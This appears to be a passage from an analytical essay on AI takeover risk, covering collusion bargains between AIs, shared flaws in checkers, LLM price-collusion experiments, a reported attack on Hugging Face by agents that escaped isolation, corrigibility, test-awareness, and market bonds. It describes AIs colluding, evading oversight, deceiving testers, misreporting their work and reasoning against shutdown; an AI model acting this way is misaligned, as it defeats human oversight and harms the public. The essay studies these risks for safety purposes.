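X and Y can strike a bargain without sharing any aim. Suppose each controls 5 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 90. If the two AIs attempt a takeover together, success gives each of them 50 per cent and failure leaves them with nothing. If the chance of success is p, each AI's expected share is 50p per cent, which is more than the 5 per cent it already has whenever p is above 0.1. X may want paperclips and Y may want prime numbers, and neither has to dislike people, as long as both could use what people own.

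The less the AIs value additional resources, the higher the chance of success they would need before attempting a takeover. If the value of resources to them rises only with the square root of the amount, the attempt is worthwhile when p√50 is greater than √5, so p has to be above about 0.32.

Exactly opposed aims would also prevent a bargain. If X wanted as many paperclips as possible and Y wanted as few as possible, any agreement that left X better off would leave Y worse off. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can set the aims of current kinds of AI that precisely. Partly opposed aims are a weaker safeguard, because both AIs may still want to remove the people who could switch them off.

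People can also make a counteroffer. If they promise X another 15 per cent of resources for exposing Y, X can count on 20 per cent by reporting, and a takeover attempt is worthwhile for X only if p is above 0.4. X has to believe the promise, and the secure contracts that Salib and Goldstein recommend would help with that. Yudkowsky replies that people who understood an AI well enough to bargain with it would not need a second AI to watch it. That is too strong, because people who reward a report need to check it, but they can sometimes do so without understanding the reporter's motives.

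A more hopeful argument is that some AIs will probably care about people at least a little. Those AIs would have a reason to side with people, and with one another, against AIs that did not. Such a coalition might keep people alive and comfortable, but it could still decide that people should no longer be in charge.

### Five checkers with one flaw

Even honest reviewers can all overlook the same thing. Suppose five reviewers each catch 60 per cent of harmful plans and their mistakes are independent. The probability that all five miss a plan is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, so together they catch about 99 per cent. If a shared flaw disables all five one time in ten, they catch only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, and miss more than ten times as many plans.

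Extra checkers barely help once such a flaw exists. Ten would catch just under 90 per cent of harmful plans, and no number of checkers could catch more than 90 per cent. Making the flaw half as common would let the original five catch 94 per cent. More checkers also cause more false alarms. If each one wrongly objects to 5 per cent of harmless plans, and any objection stops a plan, five independent checkers will stop about 23 per cent of harmless plans, and companies would then press for weaker checks.

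A superintelligence can also keep trying. If it submits 20 different harmful plans and each has the same independent chance of approval, the chance that at least one passes is about 19 per cent without the shared flaw and 90 per cent with it. It could raise its chances further by studying the checkers and writing plans that exploit the flaw. People therefore have to treat a rejected harmful plan as evidence against the system that wrote it, and limit that system's further attempts.

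Shared flaws are likely because AI companies draw on many of the same sources. They train models on much of the same public text, so a mistaken belief common in that text can turn up in all the models. If several firms adapt the same base model, a weakness in it may survive in every product. Rivals may also rent computers from the same cloud company or install the same software, so one intrusion could disable them all. In Alice's world, the international body that sets the common norms is another source that the companies share.

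### Prices that rise without an agreement

The best-studied form of collusion between AI systems is collusion on prices. In the standard experiment, sellers repeatedly set prices, and customers buy more from the cheaper ones. At the competitive price, no seller can earn more in that period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge.

High prices can last if sellers fear a price war. Suppose that each of two sellers earns 4 per period while both charge a high price and 2 when both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 6 once, and then 2 in every later period because the rival retaliates. Keeping the price high is at least as good when

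4/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5.

This condition has the same form as Thompson's condition for an AI that skims. In Thompson's case, patience protected people from losing everything at once, but here it makes them pay more.

In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello found that simple learning algorithms could learn to charge more than the competitive price without being instructed to do so. Each seller used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each possible price by trial and error. The algorithms answered price cuts with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. Critics doubted that companies would use these algorithms, which needed long and costly training and were easy for competitors to exploit.

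The result also depends on the algorithm and the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve an algorithm called UCB had settled near the competitive price, but two UCB sellers kept prices close to the maximum.

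Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without long training in pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. They could see up to 100 periods of past prices and leave notes for themselves, but could not message each other. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompt wordings, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to a monopolist's under the wording that repeated the profit goal, while the wording that mentioned the extra sales from lower prices had a weaker effect.

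Many of the notes that mentioned price wars advised avoiding them. To test whether such advice affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the experiment to earlier points and inserted it into an agent's notes. The agent then set higher prices. It is unclear which training texts taught the models to avoid price wars, but if the habit comes from public writing, models from different companies could share it.

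The problem persists in more capable models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Asking a model about its intentions is also a weak safeguard. GPT-4 told a user that it would not help sellers collude, although agents based on GPT-4 had kept prices high in the experiment.

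Agents can also divide a market or propose a deal. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market between them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". The paper also warns that agents may communicate in ways that people do not recognise as communication.

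Some of these experiments amount to a partial test of Drexler's conditions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one difference at a time:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient and an impatient agent | 10% |
| An agent with more market data and one with less | 7% |
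| A patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Different aims, unequal information and incompatible methods weakened collusion, much as Drexler would expect. Adding sellers weakened it only from the fourth seller on, and three sellers charged higher prices than two did. Differences in ability did not weaken it, because the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. That is a bad sign for an economy where one superintelligence is somewhat ahead of the rest. All the language models in the table came from the same family, so Keppo and colleagues did not test whether models from different companies would find it harder to collude.

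Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every period. Agents that worked from summaries and chose a range of prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced agents of the same kind. But when different designs competed, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost. An inspector who looked only at the models and their instructions could miss this.

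*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) argues that AI cartels will be much more stable than human ones, because AIs can search the whole price history for signs of cheating, punish it without relenting, and change strategy too quickly for people to follow. The results with five sellers show that this does not happen automatically, but they come from models far below superintelligence. Superintelligences might solve the coordination problems that these models could not.

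Real markets are also more complicated than the experiments. Keppo and colleagues write that there is little public data on companies using language models for pricing because the practice is so new. They cite a study of older pricing software at German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose only if all the local competitors had adopted it. Fish and colleagues cite evidence that markups grew faster at firms using AI pricing than at other firms, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

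Moreover, the agents in the pricing experiments were serving the sellers they worked for, who wanted more profit and got it at their customers' expense. These results show that AIs can coordinate without an agreement, but they provide little evidence about whether AIs would combine against the companies that run them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, agents combined against its wishes to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected the investigation to find only a few agents that had escaped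 separately, or one agent with several helpers.

That leaves about 500 agents that used the board and did not join, but they cannot all be counted as refusals, because they were not all active at the same time. The 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began give a better measure. METR found that more than 90 per cent of these joined, so at most about 50 stayed out. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. The unsigned website *The Hugging Face Incident* claims that three agents considered warning a human and that METR found no evidence that any agent tried.

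According to METR, agents joined even though they realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They thought the attack would help the group cheat on the test, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, although many of these believed they had already spoiled their chances. Drexler's game assumes that a selfish system will betray the group when this pays. Agents that are loyal to one another would need a larger reward to betray the group, or might not respond to a reward at all.

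The agents in this attack were not rivals, however. Greenblatt (2026) writes that one internal OpenAI model was the main participant and that another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The agents had similar origins and a common goal, and they could talk freely once they had found the board. Nearly every condition in Drexler's table therefore favoured collusion. The attack is strong evidence against using many copies of one model to police each other, but much weaker evidence about competing systems from different firms. It also shows that a company can believe its agents are separated when they are not.

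The investigation had a similar weakness. METR's team had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, and had AI agents that it describes as often unreliable do much of the reading. For this work, OpenAI gave the team free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

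## What alignment each system needs

Fines, rival reviewers and secure contracts change what a superintelligence can expect from acting on its aims, but not the aims themselves. Alignment changes W, the value a system places on a successful takeover in the stability condition V > pW + (1 − p)L. A system that would rather be directed by humans than rule has a W below V, the value of carrying on, so it would not attempt a takeover even if success were certain.

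*Giving AIs safe motivations* sets about the same requirement, that a system's motivations prevent rogue behaviour even where it could get away with it. An economy run by superintelligences would probably offer such opportunities every day. But a low W does not protect the towns downstream of Alice's data centre, because SuperMind could have no wish to rule anybody and still take their river on her orders.

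### Values, instructions and correction

An AI can count as aligned under at least three standards, which give different results for the river:

| Standard | If Alice orders the diversion, SuperMind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing human values | refuses if it thinks the harm to the towns too great | it may also refuse to let people change its values |
| Following instructions within the law | refuses if the diversion is illegal | it will do any harm that the law allows |
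| Accepting correction | starts, and stops when someone with authority tells it to | somebody has to notice in time |

Shared values would cover cases nobody foresaw. But people disagree about values, and *What Success Might Look Like* recommends against building AIs with human values. AIs would have different roles and responsibilities in society from people, and what matters is that the whole arrangement produces results people value.

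Shared values could also work against human control. A parent would refuse a drug that made her stop loving her children, even if the drug were otherwise harmless. *Taming the alignment problem* says that a very intelligent system that reasons about consequences might likewise oppose being switched off or given a new goal, because either would prevent it from achieving its current goal. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it allows people to do both.

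Corrigibility is hard to add to a system that already has other goals. Suppose SuperMind values only the data centre, at 100 if it is finished and 0 if Alice cancels it. If resisting her reduces that value by 5 whether or not it succeeds, SuperMind expects to gain by resisting whenever its chance of success is above 5 per cent. Designers could remove this motive by making SuperMind value cancellation at 100 as well. But it would then have no reason to keep the off switch working, and if they set the figure slightly too high, it would try to get the project cancelled.

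Google DeepMind aims for something close to the second standard. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) want advanced systems to follow human instructions accurately and without unethical shortcuts. Their example is an AI that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken. The customer never mentioned hacking, so the AI has to know what the customer would have objected to in order to follow the instruction properly.

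For this reason, *How to specify an alignment target*, from the same newsletter as the story about Alice, suggests that following instructions reliably may amount to sharing the instructor's values. That seems too strong, because an interpreter can know exactly what a speaker means without agreeing with it. But the difference between following instructions and sharing values shrinks as the work gets harder to follow. Alice can't check most of SuperMind's plan, so nearly all of it depends on SuperMind's guess about what she would have wanted.

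The scenario requires the third standard, corrigibility, because people cannot control systems that refuse correction. But corrigibility is not enough, because if only Alice has the authority to correct SuperMind, the towns have no protection from her.

### When an obedient system harms other people

Suppose Alice knows the diversion will drain the towns' water supply, orders it anyway, and tells SuperMind to keep it secret until the gates are open. A perfectly obedient SuperMind would carry out her orders without any technical fault.

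In a company staffed by people, Alice would need surveyors, engineers and gate operators, and any of them could refuse or call a newspaper. If she needs ten people and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten comply is about 35 per cent, whereas ten obedient copies of SuperMind would always comply.

The loss of this check would matter most in government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that a state must verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before it entrusts its power to them. Otherwise, a minister who planned to arrest the opposition would need far fewer willing people than any minister has needed before.

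O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, turn this into a general proposal for AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. The law would place duties on the agents themselves, and designers would build the agents to put those duties above their owners' instructions. The agents would be legal actors but not legal persons, so they could have duties without a person's full rights. This differs from Salib and Goldstein's plan, in which AIs would own property and sue for damages. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a similar status in Spanish law.

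In an earlier series of posts, also called *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe warns against relying on punishing an AI's owner to deter lawbreaking, and argues that a superintelligence aligned only with its principal's intentions would be lawless by default. If breaking a law would earn Alice's company 10 million dollars and carries a one in ten chance of a 50 million dollar fine, the expected fine is 5 million. An AI that serves only the company would therefore break the law, while a law-following AI would refuse whatever the expected profit.

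The series also argues that lawless agents undermine stabilising agreements. Two countries might agree not to attack each other's data centres, but neither could rely on the agreement if the other's AIs would break it on request. If each could verify that the other's AIs treated the agreement as binding law, both countries would have less reason to strike first.

A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, the first post in the series, objected that a law which is obviously good in all circumstances is redundant, because an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. O'Keefe means only a defined set of human-made rules, and thinks there are probably enough worthwhile ones to matter. O'Keefe's argument is stronger, because the objection assumes that somebody has already succeeded in giving the AI human preferences. A rule against poisoning reservoirs is useful precisely when nobody has.

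Lawful harm is a more serious problem. If the towns have no legal right to the river, a law-following SuperMind will divert it. A superintelligence could also exploit gaps in the law faster than a parliament could close them, unless its designers required it to follow a law's purpose as well as its wording. The designers would have to decide what it should do when the law is unclear. An agent that refused any task with a 1 per cent chance of being illegal would be nearly useless to a business, while one that accepted a 40 per cent chance would often break the law.

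The proposal also depends on who writes the laws. A government that controlled the legislature could legalize the arrest of its opponents and then order it. Law-following AI would still slow this down, because the government would have to change the law in public before acting.

Nobody knows yet how to build a duty to obey the law into an agent so that it lasts. An agent might obey only when it expected an inspection. Hernandez Delgado therefore examines the idea's technical feasibility as well as its legal basis. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account a first step. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise the ideas without claiming that the participants agreed.

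### Fixed, self-determining and revised targets

Whichever standard the designers choose, they have to turn it into something they can train a system on. *How to specify an alignment target* divides this into three steps. Designers start with a broad idea, write a detailed specification that the public can debate, and translate it into training material. Each step can introduce an error. For example, the idea might be that SuperMind should not harm the public, and the specification might require it to leave every town enough drinking water. If the training examples cover only wells and reservoirs, SuperMind may not apply the rule to a river.

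The same essay sorts alignment targets by how far people can change them later. People write a fixed target once, and the AI follows it forever. A fixed target is predictable, and no later dictator can rewrite it. *Static vs dynamic alignment* adds that it needs a simpler training procedure and less situational awareness from the AI. But any mistake is permanent. If Jane Austen's England had written its values into a superintelligence, the AI would still be enforcing a social order that most people now find unjust.

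A self-determining target is a procedure the AI follows to work out for itself what to value. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the AI does what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does, and had better self-control. This could correct errors people have not noticed and keep up as people change. But nobody can check the answer. If SuperMind reports that better-informed townspeople would happily give up their river, the actual townspeople cannot show that it is wrong. They also get only one attempt at writing the procedure.

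With a continuously revised target, people can change the AI's values altogether or tell it to stop doing something it is convinced they want. Of these targets, only this one preserves the kind of human control the scenario requires. Its main drawback is political, because whoever sets the target has power over every system that follows it. People would also need the AI's help to understand what they were choosing, so they could end up approving whatever it explained most persuasively.

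A target that is meant to be revised can also become fixed by accident. Suppose a laboratory retrains each new model to an updated target, until one model becomes so capable that the method no longer works on it. That model keeps the last target permanently. The same happens if people stop asking for changes.

Alignment researcher Jan Leike has proposed a way to keep revision going on a large scale. Small groups of randomly chosen citizens would discuss difficult questions of value with help from experts and AI. A language model trained on their discussions would then simulate further assemblies to answer millions of new questions. The real groups could meet again whenever views changed. Existing efforts are much more modest, such as OpenAI's pilot studies, in which about 1,000 people reviewed the behaviour of its models and proposed rules. Leike's simulated assemblies would address far more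 questions, but their answers would be predictions of what people would say, so the real groups would need the power to overrule them.

*What Success Might Look Like* also favours continuous revision, and suggests training AIs to like good ratings from people. Bob might then be tempted to leave out bad news if he learns that Alice rates his demonstrations more highly without it. The essay therefore proposes having other people review an AI's actions much later, and training AIs from the start not to influence people in order to make their ratings more predictable. Delay helps because a reviewer who visits the towns six months later can see whether the taps still run.

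The essay also proposes mixing the types of target. A few prohibitions, such as never synthesising a dangerous pathogen, would be as close to permanent as possible, while weaker guidelines would stay open to revision. This seems sensible as long as the permanent list stays very short.

### How many misaligned systems an economy can tolerate

Some systems will turn out misaligned whatever the target, so the arrangement has to survive a certain number of them. As an illustration, let m be the misaligned systems' share of total capability, and suppose that one unit of capability used in attack can overcome k units used in defence. The aligned systems then hold out as long as

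km < 1 − m, or m < 1/(1 + k).

| Effectiveness of attack relative to defence (k) | Misaligned share must stay below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

Each system matters in proportion to its share of total capability, so a single system that controls a third of the world's computing power could matter more than a million small ones. The distribution of failures also matters. If there are four equally capable classes of superintelligence and one whole class is misaligned, the misaligned share is 25 per cent, and defence fails against any attack with a k of 3 or more. If instead 1 per cent of the copies in every class are misaligned, defence holds for any k below 99.

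Engineered diseases probably have a very high k. An attacker needs one release, while defenders have to detect the disease, develop a treatment and get it to billions of people. Attacks on software that almost every machine uses probably have a very high k too, since the attacker needs one flaw and the defenders have to repair every copy. Tampering with the training of the next generation of AIs may have an even higher k, because a small change could be very hard to find and would spread to everything built afterwards. Taking over a market or holding territory should have a much lower k, because both require a long, visible effort while everyone else responds.

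People can lower k. Stockpiled masks, wastewater monitoring and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine make a disease less useful as a weapon, and they work whether or not anybody has solved alignment.

For the worst weapons, one attacker may be enough, so the share is the wrong thing to count. Suppose a billion copies of SuperMind each independently have a one-in-a-billion chance of releasing a pathogen. The chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent. If every copy can reach the equipment, no achievable level of alignment makes this safe, so people would have to control the equipment as well.

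The formula also assumes that all the misaligned systems act together. If their goals differ and they cannot agree, each can attack with only its own share. But the misaligned share may grow over time, especially if safer systems cost more to run.

### Drift when systems build their successors

Once superintelligences design their own successors, each generation has to pass its alignment on to the next. Suppose that each new generation has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its intended aims, that failures are independent, and that nobody repairs them. After 50 generations, or twelve and a half years at four generations a year, the chance that a line of systems is still aligned is 0.99⁵⁰, about 60 per cent. If many separate lines exist, roughly 40 per cent of them will be misaligned by then, enough for the aligned systems to lose even if attack is only twice as effective as defence.

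People can reduce these failures by testing each successor before they release it. If tests catch 90 per cent of the failures and developers correct every one they catch, the failure rate per generation falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and about 95 per cent of lines survive 50 generations. If the tests catch only half, about 78 per cent survive. For 99 per cent to survive, no more than about one generation in 5,000 can fail unnoticed.

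Repair can also come late. Suppose 1 per cent of aligned lines go wrong in each generation, and people find and repair 10 per cent of the lines that are already misaligned. The misaligned share then stops growing when the two flows are equal, which happens when

0.01(1 − m) = 0.1m, or m = 1/11.

The share of misaligned lines settles at about 9 per cent. If lines go wrong at rate f and people repair them at rate q, the share settles at f/(f + q). For equally capable lines, this stays below 1/(1 + k) only if q/f is greater than k, the factor by which attack outperforms defence. That is easy at a k of 2 and almost impossible at a k of 99, where people would have to repair more than 99 per cent of misaligned lines in each generation.

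These sums are optimistic because they treat errors as random, whereas a misaligned system would try to build a successor that shared its own aims and passed the tests. Every line might also use the same training method, so a flaw in that method could misalign them all in one generation. But the 99 per cent figure is only an assumption, and superintelligences that wanted to preserve their aims might do so much more reliably.

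Under continuous revision, a successor's aims are supposed to differ from its predecessor's, so inspectors could not find faults just by comparing the two. They would need a reliable record of which changes people had approved, and would have to treat every other change as a fault. *What Success Might Look Like* proposes patching the current generation after each revision but relying mainly on training the new values into the next generation from the beginning, on the expectation that this will be more robust.

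Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, does not require a solution to guarantee permanent safety, or safety for systems more capable than the ones it was found for. Developers who succeeded with one generation of superintelligence would have to succeed again with the next.

### What tests of current systems have found

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the best result of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it was given or to take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had also broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

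Anthropic, however, raised its estimate of the danger after a series of incidents that its earlier tests had not led it to expect. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from the company's most capable public model as "very low". On 1 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept that rating.

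In four tests of hacking ability, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

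The false briefing makes it hard to infer Claude's aims from these incidents. They do show that a model's beliefs about tests can make its behavior misleading. It may behave better than it otherwise would if it suspects a test, or do more damage if it believes nothing around it is real.

A model can stay within its user's instructions and still help that user harm someone else. The Opus 5.5 system card reports that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's tests of AI agents. It also helped most often with harmless and dual-use security work, so it may refuse fewer requests of every kind.

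A central claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. The company bases this on experience with earlier models, work with adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It considers the second and third grounds enough to make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". The four together support "very unlikely" only if they do not share a weakness, and a model that could recognise tests would undermine both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models change suddenly as they grow.

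Outside checks do not yet fill the gap. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release with ten working days of access, but it studied only the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

In late September, OpenAI's test results led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Accurate reporting matters especially for human control, because people can't correct an action they haven't heard about.

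The fault seems to be connected with the model's greater persistence. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits. Customers want both, so the difficulty is likely to return with each more capable model.

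Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes a real case of a successor that got worse and a developer that noticed. It reports that OpenAI will look for the cause, then train the same base model again with rewards for the right behaviour. Retraining is risky if developers repeat it until a model passes the tests. Suppose one attempt in ten removes the fault, and the tests miss one faulty model in ten. Of every 100 attempts, 10 produce a sound model that passes and 9 produce a faulty model that passes, so nearly half of the approved models are faulty. Developers can avoid much of this risk by finding out why the fault arose and by keeping some tests out of training.

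### Testing systems more capable than their testers

A failed test is informative however clever the system is. If testers catch SuperMind lying to them, they have learned something important about it. A passed test is harder to interpret, because a system might pass by recognising that it is being tested.

Suppose testers initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that SuperMind is hiding hostile aims, and that a hostile SuperMind would behave well only when it recognised a test. If a hostile SuperMind would recognise 99 per cent of tests, it would almost certainly give itself away at least once in 500 independent tests, so a clean record would reduce the testers' estimate to below 0.1 per cent. If it would recognise 99.99 per cent of tests, the same record would reduce their estimate only from 10 to 9.6 per cent.

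Present models already show some of this awareness. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The experiment is encouraging in one way, because it shows that researchers can sometimes uncover behaviour that a model doesn't show when it recognises a test. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates such awareness. It also points out that models may do reasoning that they never write down, and that many of the AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model they judge.

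Even an honest system can be so capable that people cannot reliably judge its answers. Dragan and colleagues give the example of a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that expert players did not at first recognise as good. Testers rating AlphaGo's moves might have trained it not to play that one. Dragan and colleagues propose that AI systems help to judge one another's answers, for instance by debating them in front of a person. They also propose an AI monitor that rejects an action, or refers it for review, when it cannot determine whether the action is safe. Like review by rival firms' AIs, debate helps only where a person can check the flaw that one side points out.

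Testers also cannot safely give SuperMind a real opportunity to take over the world. They can imitate one, but a more capable SuperMind requires a more convincing imitation, and the testers may be unable to tell whether SuperMind believed it. They will therefore have the weakest evidence about how SuperMind would act if the opportunity were real, which is what they most need to know. Examining the system's internal workings could help, and so could proofs about its behaviour if anyone found a way to produce them. Until then, tests can justify giving a system somewhat more freedom than its predecessor had, provided that people can still take that freedom back.

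## Market rules that make harm costly

People who cannot tell whether SuperMind is well disposed can still set the terms on which it does business. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sets out the fullest version of this idea. It describes a marketplace whose rules make harmful acts traceable and expensive.

Tomašev and colleagues designed their rules for AI agents that each fall short of general human ability. Such agents might hire one another until the group could do everything a person can, although nobody had built or tested a system with that ability. To produce a financial report, for instance, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a fourth coordinates the work. Tomašev and colleagues think their rules would also help with several systems at human level. But some of the rules are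 meant to prevent a sudden rise to superintelligence, which they expect would be hard or impossible to control. A market full of superintelligences is therefore a much harder case than the one they designed the rules for.

### One contract from registration to payment

Suppose the regional water authority offers a one-year contract to run the river's pumps and sluice gates, and Alice's company wants SuperMind to do the work.

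SuperMind first needs an identity, a cryptographic key that nobody can forge and that the market's central directory links to the company's verified legal name. Any agent that SuperMind helps create must have the same link, so SuperMind can't do harm through an agent that belongs to nobody. SuperMind then registers a role, such as water operator, and the market's software opens only the tools and data that the role requires. In that role it can move the gates but can't, for example, trade electricity.

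Because the work could do serious harm, the company also has to pay a bond into escrow, an account neither side controls. The contract sets the fee and the limits, including a minimum flow to the towns. Part of the contract is a program, called a smart contract, that releases the money when the conditions are met.

SuperMind records its decisions as it works in a log that it can add to but not edit. Each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so if anyone altered an old entry, the fingerprint in the next would no longer match. This protects entries only after SuperMind has made them, so if it tampers with the flow meter, the log will preserve a false reading.

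At the end of the year, somebody has to decide whether SuperMind kept to the contract. A simple program can compare meter readings with a limit, but it can't judge the quality of a maintenance report. Tomašev and colleagues would have an AI judge from an independent body decide whether SuperMind passes or fails. If SuperMind passes, the company gets its fee and its bond back. If SuperMind fails, the program withholds the fee and calls in the market's overseers. If malice or negligence is found, the bond goes to the towns or to an insurance pool. The market can also cancel SuperMind's key, freeze its other deposits and search its past transactions.

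Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a market may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because regulators can watch what agents do to one another even if they cannot read what happens inside them. Much of this advantage would disappear with superintelligences. A weak agent has to buy the skills it lacks, and every purchase leaves a record. SuperMind could plan the diversion, write the control software and predict the towns' response without dealing with anyone, so regulators might see nothing until it sends the command to open the gates.

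### How large the bond has to be

Let g be what the company gains from a harmful act, p the chance that the authorities catch it, and B the bond. A company that they catch loses both the gain and the bond, so its expected profit from the act is

(1 − p)g − pB.

The bond removes the profit when this is zero or less, which means

B ≥ g(1 − p)/p.

If diverting the river saves 50 million and the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the bond has to be at least 50 × 0.8/0.2, or 200 million. The result depends heavily on detection:

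| Chance of detection | Smallest bond that deters a gain of 50 million |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50 million |
| 20% | 200 million |
| 5% | 950 million |
| 1% | 4.95 billion |
| 0.1% | 49.95 billion |

The bond grows without limit as p, the chance of detection, approaches zero. Better inspection that raises this chance from 1 to 5 per cent reduces the bond by 4 billion.

Regulators will find it hard to know p, the probability that they detect an offence. If they uncover 20 offences in a year, there may have been 100 offences or 20,000. They could estimate p by staging violations and counting how many their inspectors notice, and Tomašev and colleagues want specialists to attack the market continually to find weaknesses. But a superintelligence may hide its offences better than the testers hide theirs, in which case the estimate will be too high and the bond too small.

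Honest companies pay for bonds too. If money earns 5 per cent a year, posting a bond of 200 million costs a company 10 million a year in lost income, and many small companies couldn't raise the 200 million.

A bond adds little protection against a takeover. An AI that expects to lose everything if the takeover fails already has all its wealth at stake, and nobody could collect the bond if the takeover succeeded. Bonds can still deter ordinary offences while the courts are working.

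### Harm that nobody can pay for

The formula is based on the offender's gain, not the victims' loss. A bond of 200 million might therefore deter a deliberate diversion that would do 3 billion of damage. If the same diversion happened by mistake, the towns would need the company to be liable for the 2.8 billion that the bond didn't cover.

Liability requires someone to blame, but when a long chain of agents causes harm, each may be responsible for only a small part of it. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law, which holds a firm liable as a whole without first dividing the blame among its employees. Courts could treat a group of agents the same way. That seems workable for SuperMind, whose owner is listed in the directory.

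A harder problem arises when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a flaw in the control software has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs 100 billion, and a thorough check would reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent. The check is worth 900 million to society. But a company worth 5 billion can't lose more than that, so the check saves it only 45 million on average, and it will skip a check that costs 50 million. Higher damages would make no difference, because the company couldn't pay them.

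Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer that covers the full 100 billion would have to charge at least 1 billion without the check and 100 million with it, so the company would buy the check. Tomašev and colleagues want premiums to rise with the risk of an agent's role, and insurers to refuse cover to agents with poor controls, which would keep those agents out of the market. But the insurer must be able to verify that the company made the check. The policy must also exclude deliberate harm, because reimbursing a company for a forfeited bond would make the offence profitable again.

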